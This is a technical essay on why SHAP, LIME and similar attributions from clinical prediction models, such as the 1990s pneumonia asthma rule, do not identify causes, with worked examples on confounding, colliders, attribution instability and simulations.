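# Using explanations of black-box models to choose causal hypotheses and design studies: the risks and the tests

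## Prediction, explanation and cause

Explainable machine learning is a family of methods for describing how a predictive model turns its inputs into its outputs. Health researchers also use these methods to choose what to study next. They train a model to predict an outcome such as death or hospital readmission, use an explanation method to rank the inputs by their importance to its predictions, and treat the top-ranked inputs as candidate causes, targets for a trial, or variables to adjust for in a later study. But a model can predict well from inputs that do not cause the outcome, and the ranking does not show which inputs those are. The standard example is a pneumonia project from the 1990s, which predates the explanation methods in common use today.

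### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs far less. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The records included 46 variables describing each patient around the time of admission, such as age, other illnesses (including asthma), vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

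One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for rules of the form "if these findings hold, predict this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical example: if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a certain level, predict low risk. The program also learned a surprising rule, that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

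Asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, attribute this to effective treatment. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so asthmatics usually went straight into hospital and on to the intensive care unit. This explanation rests on clinical judgement. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about the pattern. They said it was probably real, and added that asthmatics may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. None of the 46 variables records treatment, so the models could not be used to check the explanation. The pattern itself is solid, since logistic regression learned it in the 1990s and Caruana and colleagues found it again two decades later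 with a new method and the same 14,199 patients.

The plan was to send low-risk patients home. A model that scored asthmatics as low risk would therefore have steered them away from the care that kept their death rate down, and the rule would no longer have held. The team judged its neural networks, the most accurate models it had, too risky for a clinical trial and used logistic regression instead, in which a person can correct the weight on asthma by hand. The researchers also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, but they could not rule out a similar pattern that nobody had noticed, perhaps for pregnant women.

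Cooper and colleagues knew about the general danger. Because their database held only inpatients, they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home, and they stated this assumption. It fails for asthmatics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have made the assumption unnecessary, but the team considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports further models built on data from a companion study of 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. These data are better, though doctors still chose where each patient was treated.

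### Readable models learned it too

A black-box model is a predictive model whose internal workings people cannot follow by inspection, such as a neural network or a boosted tree ensemble (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). The boundary depends partly on the reader, since most people cannot follow a decision tree with hundreds of features. Opacity does not explain the asthma episode, because the rule learner's output gave the rule in plain words, and in the logistic regression it was a single visible weight.

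The model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 was also readable. It was a generalised additive model, which has the form

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[Y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and each f is a curve for one input that a doctor can view on a chart. Their version added ten curves for pairs of inputs, and it ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, a black-box method. It also associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had flagged in the 1990s. People could notice these patterns because the model was readable, but its readability did not show that the conditions themselves lowered the risk. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) gives the same warning about additive models of deaths in intensive care, where a doctor cannot learn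 from the curves what actively lowering a patient's fever would achieve.

The sign of such a curve can also change with the analyst's choice of features, even though that choice doesn't affect what asthma does to a patient's lungs. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), if the modellers added a feature highly correlated with asthma and retrained the model, asthma would probably switch to raising the predicted risk.

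Such patterns still occur. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, a study that combines regression with explanations of a black-box model, admission to intensive care, anaemia and difficulty swallowing are each associated with lower odds of dying. The investigators attribute this to closer monitoring and treatment, not to any protective physiology.

### Describing, predicting, explaining

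Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, draw on the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between using a model to describe, to predict and to explain. This distinction clarifies what went wrong with the asthma rule, which describes and predicts well but does not explain well.

Describing means summarising patterns in the data at hand. Asthmatics in those 78 hospitals died less often, which is useful to know, at least as a record of how doctors behaved. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses the same 1989 database to describe doctors' behaviour. The risk of death jumps at certain values of a kidney test, where untreated risk should rise smoothly. The jumps suggest that doctors were changing treatment at a threshold.

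The goal of prediction is to estimate a new patient's outcome accurately. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for next year's patients would do better with the asthma rule than without it. This holds as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do now.

In Shmueli's sense, explaining means finding out what causes what, and so what would happen if somebody acted differently. The rule is misleading for this purpose. The word "explanation" is confusing here because explainable-AI methods also produce explanations, but of the model. Carriero and colleagues argue that these belong under description, because the model summarises its training data and an account of the model summarises the same data further.

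Notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes the difference exact. Write Y for the outcome and X for some variable.

- E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among people who happen to have X = x.
- E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if someone set X to x for everybody, whatever value each person would otherwise have had.

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are association, intervention, and what would have happened in circumstances that nobody observed. An ordinary predictive model estimates quantities on the first rung. A causal effect is a difference between two quantities on the second rung, which a randomised trial estimates directly.

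Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 in 100 asthmatics die when they get intensive care, 20 in 100 would die if treated at home, and 11 in 100 other patients die. If every asthmatic in the database got intensive care, a perfect predictive model gives asthmatics a 5% risk, compared with 11% for other patients. But the decision to admit asthmatics depends on their risk if treated at home, E[Y | asthma, do(care = home)], which is 20%. More records of the same kind would not help estimate this risk, because none describes an asthmatic treated at home.

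### What SHAP and LIME add

When a model is a black box, researchers usually use a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method describes the trained model's behaviour. Most post-hoc explanations in health research are feature attributions, which give each input, or feature, a score for its share in a prediction.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It scores each feature by averaging that feature's contribution to a prediction over all the sets of other features it could be added to. One patient's scores add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. Researchers pool many patients' scores to rank the features.

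LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains the prediction for a single case. It makes many altered copies of one patient's record, collects the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions. The simple model's weights are the scores.

Both methods query the model and don't track what happens to patients when someone changes their treatment. An accurate attribution for the Pittsburgh neural network would presumably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, which is the rule the team already had.

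### Three causal graphs

To tell when an association matches an effect, one needs to specify what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Three small graphs are enough for most purposes, and Carriero and colleagues give an example of each from kidney medicine.

| Role of the middle variable | Graph | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
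| Confounder: a common cause of the variable under study and the outcome | X ← Z → Y | insulin prescription ← diabetes → kidney disease |
| Mediator: a variable through which a cause produces its effect | X → M → Y | smoking → high blood pressure → kidney disease |
| Collider: a variable that two others both cause | X → C ← Y | age → hospital admission ← kidney disease |

A confounder makes X and Y move together even if X does nothing. When Z is the only confounder and the data include it, the two averages differ in a single term:

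E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Both sums run over the values z. The first weights them by how common they are among people who have X = x, and the second by how common they are in the whole population. People on insulin nearly all have diabetes, so the first average includes the harm of diabetes in insulin's apparent effect. This problem is common in treatment data. *Indication bias*, a teaching example about intensive care, asks whether moving patients there faster would prevent sepsis. How sick a patient looks on the ward affects both the speed of the transfer and the risk of sepsis, so the raw relation between delay and sepsis cannot show whether faster transfer would help.

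A mediator can instead push a real cause lower in the ranking. Once a model has a patient's blood pressure, for example, smoking adds little to the prediction. Intensive care in the pneumonia example is also a mediator (asthma → intensive care → survival). Asthma may even have lowered the death rate in those hospitals, if the effect of the care is included. The mistake would have been to remove the care and expect the death rate to stay the same.

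Colliders are the least intuitive of the three. Two causes of hospital admission may be unrelated in the general population but correlated among inpatients, because an inpatient who lacks one cause probably has the other. This problem could also arise in the pneumonia database. If doctors admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia but send other mild cases home, asthmatic inpatients will on average be less ill than other inpatients. To the extent that the 46 variables don't capture differences in severity, asthma would then look protective even if intensive care had no benefit.

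Carriero and colleagues simulated patients from a graph containing all three structures, trained a boosted tree model that predicted well, and ran SHAP on it. SHAP ranked insulin as the most important feature and smoking as the least. Older age appeared to lower the risk of kidney disease, although it raised the risk in the simulation.

### From data to clinical action

The practice under examination is a chain:

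data → model → attribution → hypothesis → study → clinical action

In *Comparative Evaluation of Explainable Machine Learning Versus Linear Regression*, Hashtarkhani, White, Hoseini and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to predict lung cancer death rates in US counties and used SHAP to rank the inputs. The model accounted for 41.9% of the variance, and smoking prevalence and housing values came out as critical. The paper presents accurate prediction as a guide to "targeted interventions". SHAP scores smoking and housing values on the same scale, but decades of other evidence established that smoking causes lung cancer, while housing values more plausibly reflect who lives in a county and what they have been exposed to.

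Problems can start with the data, which reflect the habits of the people who recorded them. The pneumonia database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so 91% of patients were recorded with a heart rate of zero. Patients without a kidney test looked safer, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who seem well. A model may learn a signal that has nothing to do with disease. Boge and Mosig cite a system for finding pneumonia on X-rays that had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, where pneumonia was more common.

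An attribution can misdescribe the model. Explanation fidelity is how correctly it describes the model, and Carriero and colleagues note that post-hoc methods tend to give up some fidelity to stay understandable. Even perfect fidelity would not justify reading a high score as a sign that changing the feature would change the outcome, because confounders, mediators and colliders all invalidate that inference. Carriero and colleagues nonetheless count generating hypotheses among the legitimate reasons to produce explanations, and when a hypothesis fails a fair test, only the resources spent on the test are lost.

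The test may address the wrong hypothesis or give a biased result. A team can run a trial on a marker such as insulin prescription and never consider smoking, because smoking ranked last. It can also adjust for a top-ranked variable to remove bias, and introduce bias instead because the variable is a mediator or a collider. Errors that reach the clinic can harm patients. A doctor who stopped insulin to protect the kidneys would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make the patient's diabetes worse.

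## What a feature attribution measures: the mathematics

A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between a model's predictions, and for a model with two features, a reader can calculate it by hand.

### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised his rule in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. Suppose there are n players, and v(S) is the payoff that a group S would earn on its own. Player j's share is

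φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include j, and |S| is the size of the group. The second bracket is what j adds by joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before j if the players turn up in random order. The share is therefore j's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. Almost anything can serve as the players, including the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial. In SHAP the players are features and the payoff is a prediction.

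Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, give an example with two features. A model scores the risk of cardiovascular disease as f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is cholesterol relative to the recommended limit and x₂ is fasting blood sugar. In the cohort, x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and x₂ between 0 and 3, so the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The patient has a value of 0 on both. To find v(S), keep the patient's own values for the features in S and average the prediction over the cohort's values for the others:

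- v(∅) = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2
- v({1}) = 0 + 1.5 = 1.5
- v({2}) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5
- v({1, 2}) = 0 + 0 = 0

With two features there are two orders of arrival, each with weight ½:

φ₁ = ½(1.5 − 2) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 2) + ½(0 − 1.5) = −1.5

The scores add up to −2, which is the patient's prediction (0) minus the average prediction (2). This property is known as completeness.

Blood sugar gets three times the SHAP value of cholesterol only because the patient is further from the cohort's average on blood sugar. The model treats the two identically, and the patient has the same value on both. Because SHAP values depend on the comparison group, they can fail to reveal a cause. In a cohort where everyone smokes the same amount, smoking gets a SHAP value of zero for every patient, however much it harms them.

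### Filling in the missing features

In the example, the features outside S took their values from the whole cohort. Statisticians call this the marginal expectation:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The alternative is the conditional expectation, which takes the missing values only from people who match the patient on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

The two agree only when the features are independent of each other (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and clinical features rarely are.

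Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much the choice can matter. Their model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it makes no use of x₂. Both features are binary, each equals 1 half the time, and they always agree, as two records of the same prescription might. Take a patient with a 1 on both. Under the conditional expectation, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so v({2}) = 1 and

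φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

Under the marginal expectation, v({2}) = v(∅) = ½ and φ₂ = 0. The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right definition all along. Their argument relies on Pearl's do-operator, which is why people call the marginal version "interventional SHAP". The name is easy to misread. Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a person's true feature and the number that someone enters into the algorithm, and their intervention changes only the number:

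E[ output | do(inputs in S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

This equation relies on only one causal fact, that a program's inputs cause its output, so it holds for any model, whatever the biology. An interventional SHAP value for blood pressure describes how the prediction changes when someone types in a different blood pressure. A drug that lowered the patient's actual blood pressure might also change their kidney function, heart rate and other features, and it would change the outcome only to the extent that blood pressure affects it.

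Ter-Minassian and colleagues spell out the clinical question behind each version, and neither question is about treatment. The marginal version measures how much the predicted probability changes, on average, when we copy our patient's value of feature j into a random patient's record, having already copied a random set of our patient's other values. The conditional version compares the average prediction for people who match our patient on a random set of other features with the average for people who also match on j.

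The marginal version mixes values from different people, so it may query the model about patients who could not exist. The conditional version still explains the model's output, so Ter-Minassian and colleagues consider it misleading to call this version "true to the data", as people often do. If a poorly fitted model has missed a relationship in the data, the scores will miss it too. Some other variants take a causal graph as an input, so they are only as reliable as the graph.

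LIME avoids v(S) but requires other choices. It finds the linear function a + b·z that minimises

Σ w(z) [ f(z) − (a + b·z) ]² + a penalty on large or numerous weights b

Here each z is an altered copy of the patient's record, and w(z) is larger for copies more like the original. The analyst decides how to alter the record and how quickly w falls with distance from the original, and these decisions can change the scores for the same patient and model.

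### A helpful drug with a harmful score

An invented example shows how far a correct attribution can be from the causal effect. Doctors give sicker patients a higher dose of a drug, but nobody records how sick the patients are. Severity U has mean 0 and variance 1. The dose, measured from its average, is X = U + noise, where the noise is independent and also has variance 1. Both are normally distributed. The outcome is a symptom score, and higher is worse:

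Y = −X + 3U

Each extra unit of the drug lowers the symptom score by 1, and each extra unit of severity raises it by 3.

A model that has only the dose must in effect use it to guess severity. The best guess is U = x · Cov(U, X) / Var(X) = x/2, because the covariance is 1 and the variance of X is 2. So

E[Y | X = x] = −x + 3(x/2) = +0.5x

E[Y | do(X = x)] = −x + 3(0) = −x

In the second line, someone sets the dose without regard to severity, so average severity stays at 0. With only one feature, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP agree. For a patient at X = 2, the SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction, or 1 − 0 = +1. Raising the dose from 0 to 2 lowers Y by 2, but the positive SHAP value makes a high dose appear to worsen symptoms.

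No other function of the dose predicts Y better, so the problem is not in the model. More patients would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. The attribution already describes the model perfectly, so its fidelity cannot be improved.

Information about severity would help. Suppose the records include a severity score equal to U plus an independent error with variance s². The dose then has a weight of −1 + 3/(2 + 1/s²) in the best predictor, and the results for the patient at X = 2 are as follows.

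| Inputs to the model | Weight on dose | Marginal SHAP value of dose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose only | +0.5 | +1 |
| Dose and a severity score with error variance 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose and a severity score with error variance 0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dose and exact severity | −1 | −2 |

The drug looks useless when the severity score is mediocre, and half as effective as it is when the score is better. Researchers who have only the ranking cannot tell which row of the table applies to their data.

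Even when the model has exact severity, conditional SHAP can hide the dose's effect. Take a patient with X = 2 and U = 1, whose prediction is −2 + 3 = 1. Marginal SHAP gives −2 to the dose and +3 to severity, which are the true effects relative to the average patient. For conditional SHAP, v({dose}) = 1, v({severity}) = 2 and v({dose, severity}) = 1, so the dose gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 2) = 0. A high dose suggests that the patient is very ill, which here raises the dose's attribution by exactly enough to cancel the drug's benefit.

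### When the model's curve is a causal effect

Marginal SHAP succeeded in the last row of the table because the model had the only confounder, measured without error. A general result lies behind this. It concerns the partial dependence plot, a common way of displaying a black-box model. To draw one, an analyst sets feature X to the same value x for every patient in the data, leaves each patient's other features C as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of x:

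PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, cᵢ)

Marginal SHAP defines v({X}) in the same way. If f is additive, a patient's SHAP value for X is the height of this curve at the patient's value minus its average height over the cohort. If X interacts with other features, its SHAP value also includes a share of those interactions.

In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out that this average has the same form as the earlier formula for E[Y | do(X = x)], with all the other features C in place of the single confounder Z.

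The curve therefore shows the causal effect of X on Y if f is close to the true average outcome, and if the other features C satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion:

1. No feature in C is an effect of X, whether direct or indirect.
2. The features in C block every back-door path between X and Y, meaning every path that has an arrow pointing into X.

Confounding arises through back-door paths, such as dose ← severity → symptoms. Including severity in C blocks that path. A collider blocks the path it is on unless C includes the collider or one of its effects, so adding features can introduce bias. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which one variable is a confounder on one path and a collider on another. The data must also contain patients at each dose across the range of the other features, or the model has to extrapolate.

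A feature that is an effect of the outcome can never meet the criterion, because the arrow Y → X is itself a back-door path, with no intermediate variable that could block it. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who estimates students' hours of study from their grades. The estimates may be good, but adding points to a student's grade does not increase the hours studied. Similarly, a blood marker that rises because of a disease may predict the disease very well, yet a drug that lowers the marker may not help the patient.

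Zhao and Hastie use the method to estimate how air pollution affects house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution causes none of the other predictors, such as crime, room numbers and distance from the centre, and that these predictors block every back-door path. They acknowledge that these assumptions are their own subjective judgement. In all three black-box models, predicted prices barely change until pollution reaches a fairly high level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

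*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explains that nobody can verify or refute the back-door criterion from observational data alone. A team has to justify it with knowledge of how the variables arise, and a model's accuracy on new patients is not evidence that it holds.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Zhao and Hastie chose one variable, pollution, and argued that the others were suitable for adjustment. A SHAP ranking covers every feature, so a causal reading would need the criterion to hold for each of them in turn. Epidemiologists know a version of this mistake from ordinary regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named it after the table in many medical papers that lists all the coefficients from a single model as though they all meant the same kind of thing.

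Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the researchers adjust for them:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·smoking + β₃·age

Suppose that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect stroke. Then β₁ is the total effect of HIV, but β₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, and β₃ leaves out age's effect through smoking or HIV. All three coefficients are causal effects, but because β₂ and β₃ are only partial effects, a reader who compares them with β₁ will underrate smoking and age if the omitted routes also raise the risk.

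If an unmeasured variable affects both smoking and stroke, the estimate for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the new path. The estimate for smoking, however, is now confounded. Adjusting for smoking, which the HIV estimate requires, also biases the estimate for age, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured variable. Westreich and Greenland recommend building a separate model for each effect of interest.

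*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* describes the practice as still common and illustrates the problem with pre-eclampsia and preterm birth in 2,963,888 Californian births. A causal reading of a SHAP ranking is even less justified than one of the usual Table 2, for which researchers at least chose the adjustment variables with one exposure in mind. A black-box model's features are included because they were available or improved the predictions.

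The back-door criterion fails whenever one feature in the model affects another. If the model includes both age and blood pressure, for example, age fails the first condition because it affects blood pressure. Most clinical datasets contain many such pairs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show what it calls natural direct effects on the model's output, which are the effects of changing one variable while every other variable keeps its original value. To show the total effect on the output, an analyst has to supply a causal model and let the change affect the other variables.

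### What the scores reveal about the model itself

A SHAP value is not a safe guide in general, even to how the model would respond if this patient's dose were slightly higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, a large group of methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

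The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction, as in the cholesterol example. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, each feature's score in that model is the sum of its scores in the other two.

A model with one feature shows why a SHAP value doesn't determine which way the prediction would move if the feature changed. Suppose that the prediction at a dose of 2 is 1, and that the average prediction over the cohort is 0. By completeness, the SHAP value is 1, whether the predicted risk rises, falls or stays flat as the dose passes 2. Adjusting the predictions for patients far from that dose can keep the average at 0 in all three cases. By linearity, the same argument applies to each feature's curve in an additive model with many features.

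The result concerns any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether raising a feature slightly raises the prediction. The rule's sensitivity is how often it says yes when the prediction does rise, and its specificity is how often it says no when the prediction does not. In the worst case over the class of models, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof applies to classes of models flexible enough to change their predictions far from the patient without changing them nearby, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

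This is a worst case, so many individual SHAP values may still indicate the right direction. But nobody can count on that without checking the model another way.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a marginal SHAP value there is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. The gradient, which is the slope of the prediction at the patient's values, is correct by definition for very small changes. For larger changes, one can simply enter the new value and look at the new prediction. This works for any model, but it describes only the model. In the dose example, entering a dose of 3 instead of 2 would correctly show the prediction rising from 1 to 1.5, even though the higher dose would improve the patient's symptoms.

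Fokkema et al. (2023) prove a related theorem about advice to individuals. No single attribution method can always both point to a change that would get a person a better decision from the model and be robust, meaning that people who differ only slightly get similar scores. The paper gives counterexamples for LIME and SHAP, among others. One way around the theorem is to report a set of several attributions instead of one.

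Work by Günther showed that attributions for single cases are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and a user cannot tell from the scores whether the model is simple enough. A later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proposes making the provider responsible for checking. Its card for SHAP in medical diagnosis presents several explanations to show how stable the scores are. It also covers whether the scores are connected to the prediction, which is possible only if the features do not interact strongly. A doctor could use such a card to decide when to disregard a SHAP value, but it would not reveal the unmeasured severity in the dose example, where the model is a straight line and SHAP describes it perfectly.

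### Equally accurate models with different rankings

A team trains one of many possible models that would have predicted equally well, and the ranking of features can depend on which one they get.

Suppose two features always have the same value, so that x₁ = x₂. Then every model of the form

f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

makes the same predictions, whatever the number a. The marginal SHAP values are a and 1 − a times the patient's distance from the average. With a = 1 all the credit goes to x₁, with a = 0 it all goes to x₂, and with a = 2 the score for x₂ has the opposite sign. No amount of data can favour one of these models over another. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally for every a, but only because it gives credit to features whether or not the model uses them.

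Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise, often determines which of the models is selected. A ridge penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is smallest at a = ½, so it splits the credit equally. A lasso penalty, which adds up their absolute values, is the same for every a between 0 and 1, so the result may depend on a detail of the software. When the features are similar but not identical, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. The dropped feature then looks irrelevant, although it may be the one that affects patients.

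*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes the wider error of explaining a phenomenon with a model optimised for prediction, without considering the trade-offs of that optimisation. Regularisation deliberately biases a model, because a somewhat wrong model can predict new cases better than one that tries to estimate every effect correctly. Models biased in different ways can predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations. Del Giudice adds that a variable may contribute more to prediction merely because it is measured with less error. He also concedes that faulty reasoning can reach a true conclusion, so a top-ranked feature may well be a cause.

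A theorem from 2026 turns the problem of correlated features into an impossibility result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, list three things a user might want from a ranking:

- It agrees with the scores of the model it describes.
- It stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

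The proof is short. Suppose retraining sometimes produces a model that scores feature j above feature k, and sometimes one that scores k above j. A ranking without ties must put one of them first, say j. If the ranking never changes, j also comes first for the models that score k higher, so the ranking disagrees with those models. No ranking can therefore be free of ties, unchanged by retraining, and always in agreement with the model at once. The proof has also been checked by computer.

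It is difficult to say how often retraining reverses the order of features by attribution. Caraker and colleagues prove that a reversal is always possible when correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method is random and treats them alike. A deterministic training method avoids the problem only when the data stay the same, because it then returns the same model. A small update to the data can still change the order.

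The kind of model affects how unequal the scores become. In boosting, once the early trees have used one of two correlated features, the other has little left to add, so a chance early difference between their scores persists. The paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation, or about 5 at ρ = 0.9. Its simulations at that correlation gave ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, and it presents the formula as a rough guide. In a random forest, the trees are built independently, and the scores even out as more trees are added.

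In one study, researchers trained 50 boosted tree models with different random seeds on a standard breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features. Two measures of cell size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one of the features was clearly more important to the predictions. Overall, 37% of pairs were unstable, meaning that they swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons. Each seed also changed the split between training and test data, which caused some of the instability. With the data held fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell to 23%. Across 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

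It matters little whether a team follows up the perimeter or the area of a cell nucleus. The choice would be much more important if the features were two drugs that doctors usually prescribe together, and the random seed determined which one went into a trial.

Different explanation methods can also rank the features differently for the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

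Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values, and reporting a tie where the average cannot separate two features. In simulated data, this brought the rate of swaps below 1%. On the breast cancer pair, the rate was still around 30% for averages of 25 models. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models and so no second average to compare. Still, averaging takes little effort, and it helps protect a team from basing a study on a chance result of one training run.

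Averaging attributions over many models does not protect against confounding. If the team in the dose example trained 25 models on large samples, each model would put a weight of about +0.5 on the dose. The average would also be about +0.5 and very stable, even though the drug's true effect is −1.

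## Simulations in which the true causes are known

In a simulation, researchers write the equations that generate the data, so they know what changing any variable would do. They then train a model on the generated records, explain it, and compare the attributions with the effects they built in. This comparison isn't possible with real patients, because nobody can look up the true effect of a drug or a habit.

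One simulation is enough to prove that an accurate model with a correct explanation can mislead people about causes. It cannot show how often this happens in hospital data, because the researchers chose the causal graph, often to illustrate a particular mistake. Simulations that sample many graphs at random give a better estimate, but it still depends on how the researchers sample them.

### Smoking, age and insulin

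In the kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues, SHAP ranked insulin first and smoking last, and older age appeared to lower the risk. The model predicted kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. They trained it on 20,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 100,000. All the patients were in hospital, and their records did not include diabetes. The model's AUROC was 0.80, meaning that 80% of the time it gave a higher risk to a random patient with kidney disease than to a random one without it. The predicted risks also matched the actual frequencies, so this was a good clinical model by the usual standards.

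The explanation attributed smoking's effect to high blood pressure, the mediator. Restricting the data to inpatients reversed the sign for age, because hospital admission is a collider. Insulin was a proxy for diabetes, which was missing from the records, and would probably have lost its importance if they had included it. These errors are easy to diagnose when the causal graph is known, but real datasets may have hundreds of predictors and no agreed graph.

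SHAP correctly described the pattern for age among inpatients, and Carriero and colleagues suggest keeping age in a model meant for similar hospitals. An unexpected sign therefore does not prove that a model is faulty, and doctors cannot reliably vet a model by checking whether its explanations agree with medical knowledge.

An earlier simulation shows that an importance ranking can badly underrate a cause that acts through a mediator. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, generated 10,000 records of nine variables. One of them, X, affected the outcome through a mediator and had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. When all eight predictors were in the model, a random forest gave nearly all the importance to a variable caused by the outcome. X looked unimportant in the forest's built-in importance scores, in its SHAP values, and in the SHAP values of a neural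 network. After Vowels removed the mediator and the variable caused by the outcome, the neural network's SHAP values picked out X, but the random forest gave more importance to a by-product of the mediator than to X.

Vowels also built a dataset in which eight independent causes had equal effects. There, every method correctly rated them as equally important.

### A large breakfast

A feature can also earn a score by helping the model to interpret another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a doctor who measures blood glucose to check for diabetes, in a patient who has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The simulated glucose reading is

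glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrate + 40 · diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast in grams, with an average of 60. Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The amount of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast and diabetes do not affect each other.

Suppose the reading is 125.

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 125 |
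|---|---|---|---|
| 40 g | 101 | 141 | 47% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 3% |

After 40 g, the reading is 24 above the value expected without diabetes and 16 below the value expected with it. It is therefore more likely to come from a patient with diabetes, by a factor of

exp[ (24² − 16²) / (2 · 10²) ] = e^1.6 ≈ 4.95

Before the test, the odds of diabetes were 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. Multiplying by 4.95 gives odds of 0.87, or a probability of 47%. After 60 g, the two distances swap places, so the odds are divided by 4.95 instead, which gives about 0.036, or a probability of 3%.

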